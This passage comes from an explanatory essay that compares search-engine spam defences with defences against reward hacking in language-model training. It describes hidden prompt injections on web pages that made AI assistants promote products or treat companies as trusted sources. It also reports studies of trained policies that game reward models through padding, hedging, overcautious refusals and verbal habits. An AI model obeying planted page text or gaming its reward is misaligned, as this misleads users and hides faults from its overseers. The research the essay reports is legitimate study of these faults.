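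Google began enforcing the reputation rule in May 2024, using human reviewers. Coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking almost immediately. Forbes and The Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs from search. The original rule applied to outside material that the host did not closely oversee, which left it unclear how much oversight was enough. In November 2024, Google extended the rule to content produced with the host's involvement. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also warned that moving a penalised section elsewhere on the same domain could lead to wider action.

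Google expected its March 2024 changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*. Google later put the reduction at 45%, but published no data outsiders could use to check the figure.

Google's effort to favor helpful content also hurt legitimate sites. Many small publishers lost most of their search traffic after an update in September 2023. HouseFresh, a site that tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its visits from Google, while large publishers with weaker reviews ranked above it. Google later invited some affected publishers to a meeting. PPC Land, a trade publication critical of Google, reported that Google staff acknowledged the harm to good sites and called it unintended, but offered neither compensation nor a quick recovery.

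### The European inquiry

Large publishers objected to the reputation rule itself. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) argued that the rule deprived thousands of publishers of income that pays for journalism. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation after its monitoring indicated that Google demoted news sites when they carried material from commercial partners. The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat businesses that depend on them and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

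Google replied in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* that readers and ranking systems both wrongly treat the rented page as the trusted host's own work. Google also said that a German court had dismissed a similar complaint and found the rule reasonable. The dispute is partly about what a penalty should do. Removing the ranking advantage a page gets from its host is milder than demoting the page, and a newspaper's coupons may be useful even if they rank high only because of its journalism.

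After offering concessions in the spring, Google adopted something close to the milder approach. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under the rule have had no effect on results shown to people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) adds that its systems may separate the section from its host so that, over time, the section ranks independently. The penalties still apply outside the area.

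The Commission welcomed this as the repeal of an unfair policy and said it would monitor how Google applied the new one, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). As of late August, the inquiry had led to a policy change but no fine.

### Product reviews after each update

Google's own figures are not enough to establish whether these efforts worked. In an independent study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues repeatedly collected results for 7,392 product-review queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year from late 2022. They obtained Google's results through Startpage, which passes searches on to Google. They then measured each page's text, its signs of search optimisation and its affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something.

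A small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in search results did. Pages that ranked higher were, on average, more optimised, had more affiliate links and showed more signs of poor writing. Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, though often only temporarily, and its results were somewhat better at the end of the year than at the start.

Google objected that the study covered only product reviews and pointed to the improvement reported in it. The narrow scope matters because reviews attract unusually heavy spam, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary searches, such as one for a train timetable. An affiliate link is also an imperfect sign of spam, since a careful reviewer may use one to pay for testing. The study is better evidence of how quickly spam returned after an update than of overall search quality.

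### Ranking competitions

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports a small experiment on how authors respond to a ranking system that stays fixed, which nobody can arrange on the open web. Students wrote short texts for 31 queries and competed for the top position, which earned a bonus towards their course grade. They did not know the ranking formula, but after each of eight rounds they saw the ranking and all the competing texts, then revised their own.

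The students mainly made their texts more like the previous winners, which were their best evidence of what the formula rewarded. Secrecy therefore slowed them down but did not stop them. Copying winners also gives a search engine some influence over what people write. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Goren, Kurland and colleagues ran competitions that deliberately favoured texts with certain properties, such as a particular length, and the participants' writing shifted towards those properties.

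*Prompt-Based Document Modifications in Ranking Competitions* (2025) tested a language model in the authors' place, having it rewrite texts in response to earlier rankings in both past student competitions and new ones. The revisions raised the texts' rankings while staying largely faithful to the originals and preserving their quality. Optimisation need not ruin a text, at least when the author is told to preserve its meaning and the ranking formula rewards relevant writing. The competitions were short and small, though, and authors could not buy links or publish thousands of pages.

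### Answers written by AI

Instead of choosing from a list of links, a growing number of people read an answer that a language model writes from several web pages, so site owners now want the model to cite or recommend their sites. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari et al., 2024) rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on each page. Adding quotations, statistics or citations to sources increased a page's share of the answer by up to about 40%, while keyword stuffing did little or nothing. The successful edits can make a page more informative, but a false statistic may work as well as a true one if the model does not check it.

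Other tactics address the model directly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) showed that text on a web page could lead the AI search tools of Bing and Perplexity to promote one product and disparage its competitors. When several sellers did this at once, each had a reason to continue, but the answers became worse for everyone.

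Companies have tried a similar approach outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 hidden instructions from 31 companies within 60 days. The companies had placed them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant, so that the assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft said it had added protections to its own assistant.

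Simple falsehoods can also work when little else has been written on a subject. The same month, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described how he had published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it, but Anthropic's Claude did not present it as fact. Google said it was working to address such attempts to manipulate its systems, and OpenAI said it acts against covert efforts to influence its tools.

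It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary use. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of 416 responses and references to the network in 8%. The two tests used different questions and models, so the figures are not directly comparable. The later study attributed most of the references to a shortage of reliable pages on the topic, the same weakness that the "miserable failure" Google bomb had exploited.

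## Which search defences carry over to reward design

Search engines and reward models both estimate quality from features that a writer can change without improving the text. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) classes keyword stuffing as an adversarial case of Goodhart's law, in which other people deliberately exploit the measure. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how content changes when authors write for a ranking system, places such writing and reward hacking under the same law. It also notes that research on reward hacking mostly follows one policy, while a ranking system shapes a population of authors who keep adapting. The matches between individual defences in the table are inferences from comparing the two fields.

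| Search defence | Nearest counterpart in training | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Clipped scores | Poorly, because clipping does not limit repetition |
| Trusted seed pages | A small share of verified answers | Well, where a reliable check exists |
| Many ranking signals | Groups of reward models | Partly, because the models share errors |
| Spam classifiers | Detectors of abnormal answers | Partly, because they can miss unfamiliar exploits |
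| Regular updates | Retraining the reward model | Well, but new exploits keep appearing |
| Secrecy | Scorers held out of training | Well for detecting exploits, but not for preventing them |

### Saturation and clipped scores

Saturation limits the total credit for repeating a word, while clipping limits each score separately. If a filler sentence adds 0.1 to the reward and scores are clipped at 1, twenty such sentences still add 2, because no single score reaches the limit. Clipping the reward for a whole answer caps the benefit of padding, but it also caps the reward for real improvements.

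The measured benefits of clipping are small, as the experiments with a teacher's token scores showed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested clipping on whole-answer rewards, using a separate "gold" reward as the truth. Clipping reduced the gap between the training reward and the gold reward from 1.86 to 1.48. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced it by about as much, to 1.42.

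The logarithmic bonus for supported claims is closer to saturation, since each extra claim adds less than the one before. But the bonus has no upper limit, and it still led to irrelevant claims. A designer could instead use the search formula and reward $F$ supported claims with $F/(F+k)$, which levels off at 1. That would limit padding with true facts but would not ensure that the facts are relevant.

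### Verified answers as trusted pages

TrustRank spread trust from a few hand-checked sites through their links. Verified answers can have a similar effect without links, because a model that learns from one also changes how it writes or scores others. In the PURE experiments, checking the answers to a tenth of the problems gave the best results, although it did not always prevent a collapse.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that some outside check is necessary. Suppose several reward models all overrate an answer by 0.3. Their scores would be the same if the answer really were 0.3 better, so comparing the scores cannot expose the error. Links within a link farm have the same weakness, because they provide no outside evidence of a page's quality.

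*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses verified answers to keep a reward model accurate during mathematics training. The team began with a rule-based checker that rarely accepted wrong answers but often rejected right ones in unusual formats. In a test with 549 correct answers, it accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct. The team therefore relied on its acceptances. For each question, they took an accepted answer, had another model introduce an error, and trained the reward model to score the original above the altered copy.

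With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from about 58% to below 52% around training step 120, while the reward approached its maximum of 1. Accuracy reached 58.05% with the updated reward model. Hong and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of only 0.54%, so the main benefit was avoiding the collapse. The method also works only when a program can check the answers, which excludes most of the ordinary writing where hedges and filler matter.

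### Many signals and groups of reward models

A page that fakes one ranking signal may still do badly on the others. The closest counterpart in training is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the designer combines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, prevented overoptimisation when the ensemble picked the best of several answers. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

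*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. The Google team pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test answers, but their scores diverged once a policy had been trained to maximise the score from one of them.

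Reward model ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the summaries they picked above the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some exploits raised the scores of every member:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but in roughly half of the trained assistant's answers.
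- Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality.
- Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the reward was for factual consistency.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all members make. If $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

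Four models cut the variance to a quarter if $\rho = 0$ and do not reduce it at all if $\rho = 1$. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a group of four was worth about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error the whole group shares.

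They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single judges and reduced overrating. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the average. The test provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time and was not trained on the scores.

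Google's ranking signals differ from one another more than the reward models in an ensemble do. Page text, links and clicks come from different sources, while the reward models usually score the same answer and are trained on similar preferences. A closer equivalent to Google's signals would combine a reward model with program tests, fact-checking and a separate measure of relevance.

### Detecting abnormal answers

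Early spam researchers found that pages with extreme statistics were often spam. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a similar pattern in hacked answers. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers $s$. Training encourages it to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The researchers then measure how far an answer lies from those of the starting model:

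$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the starting model's answers, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where those answers hardly vary. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would have a distance that large.

Hacked answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, which could help a developer decide when to stop. But GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the test may have missed unfamiliar exploits. The pattern was also unreliable in an ordinary reward model.

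The distance can also serve as a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, a Qwen model trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a drift penalty. With the distance penalty added, the InfoRM model won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

Beigi and colleagues tried to identify what a policy had learned to exploit. They trained a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set whose other answers came from the starting model. The network's score therefore estimates what training rewarded. They split this score into thousands of small features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking.

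In a policy that had learned to write long answers, 22 such features were found: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for list-like padding. In an overcautious policy, 19 were found, including seven for hedging and deference.

The combined features scored a hacked answer higher than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward. Further training that penalised these features cut the gap between the training reward and the gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41, and refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

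Google's engineers built ranking signals by hand partly so they would know what to fix, and this method offers some of the same control over a learned reward. However, it works only after training has finished, and it needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to find. Several rewards could also explain the same behaviour, so the features are only one plausible account of what training rewarded.

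### Updating the scorer

Google had to keep updating its ranking system because spammers changed their methods. A fixed reward model similarly becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model over four rounds. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges to compare pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model on these preferences and a new policy on that model's scores. In the first round, the judge's score turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from every round worked better than training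 it on only the latest ones. The policy had only 410 million parameters.

Retraining a reward model on known exploits may lead a policy to new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They collected the exploits that appeared, added about 15,000 corrective pairs to the original 30,000 training examples, and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model also hacked it, mostly in different ways.

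The team's own method, Dynalize, changes the reward during training without retraining the reward model:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\sum_j h_j$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows a listed habit and 0 otherwise. Every five training steps, a large model searches 32 recent answers for habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and adds at most one to the list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list. The method drops a habit from the list when the policy stops showing it.

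| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A detector that examines answers one at a time could easily miss the "Okay" habit, because a single "Okay" is normal. Dynalize looks for habits across answers, much as Fetterly and colleagues found template-built spam by comparing pages.

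The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. A different judge, Kimi K3, produced the same ranking, with late averages of 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without. Dynalize still responds only after a habit has appeared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on hacking that is harder to see.

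### Secrecy and held-out scorers

Google kept its ranking signals secret so that spammers could not test pages against them. A training reward cannot be hidden from the policy in this way, because the policy learns from it directly. But a developer can keep a second scorer out of training and use it only to check the results. VeriGate exposed reward hacking this way, using an independent scorer.

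The second scorer also needs to be trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two judges, one trained on the same preferences as the reward models and one that was not, and found more hacking with the second.

Independence does not make a held-out scorer correct. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models therefore tended to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended prompts, where an independent check would be most useful. Repeated use can also make a scorer less independent, because a developer who keeps choosing the version of a policy with the highest held-out score is starting to optimise for that score.

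### Where the comparison fails

A search engine cannot control spammers, who are numerous and earn money when they succeed, but a developer owns the policy and can stop training, inspect the model and return to an earlier version. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original model gave the most reliable results. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover once it had badly overoptimised, even with a new reward model. Restoring old weights does not remove bad examples from the training data, though, and the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models spread partly through examples that earlier models had written.

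Owning the policy also makes harsh penalties less risky. Google softened Penguin to reduce the harm from mistakes and from sabotage by competitors. Competitors can't get a policy penalized through sabotage, and a policy has no business to lose, so a developer can set the whole reward to zero for a suspected exploit, as Huang and colleagues did for self-praise. False alarms still matter because they discourage good writing.

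Training is also harder to defend than search because a policy can make many more attempts. The students in the ranking competition had eight rounds to work out what the formula rewarded, while the counselling policy produced 512 scored answers at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in total. With that many attempts, training can find and reinforce an exploit that was rare at first.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Answer A has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, B has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48, and C has a quality of 0.4 but the highest reward, 0.64. The starting model writes C only 2% of the time, but that would still be about ten times in a batch of 512. The formula given earlier for fully optimised training shows what happens as $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting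 model, gets weaker.

| Training | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation improves the model by replacing B with A, but stronger optimisation then replaces A with the exploit. A search engine's updates can be months apart, while a scorer used during training may need checking every few steps.

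A search engine also has readers, who can leave a bad page. During training, usually nobody reads the answers. Baldo and colleagues added a simulated patient who responded to the counsellor, with up to four counsellor replies in each conversation. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, but the benchmark score still fell as the reward rose. The simulated patient kept the conversation going where a real one might have left. Feedback from real users does not always correct the problem either, as the GPT-4o update showed.
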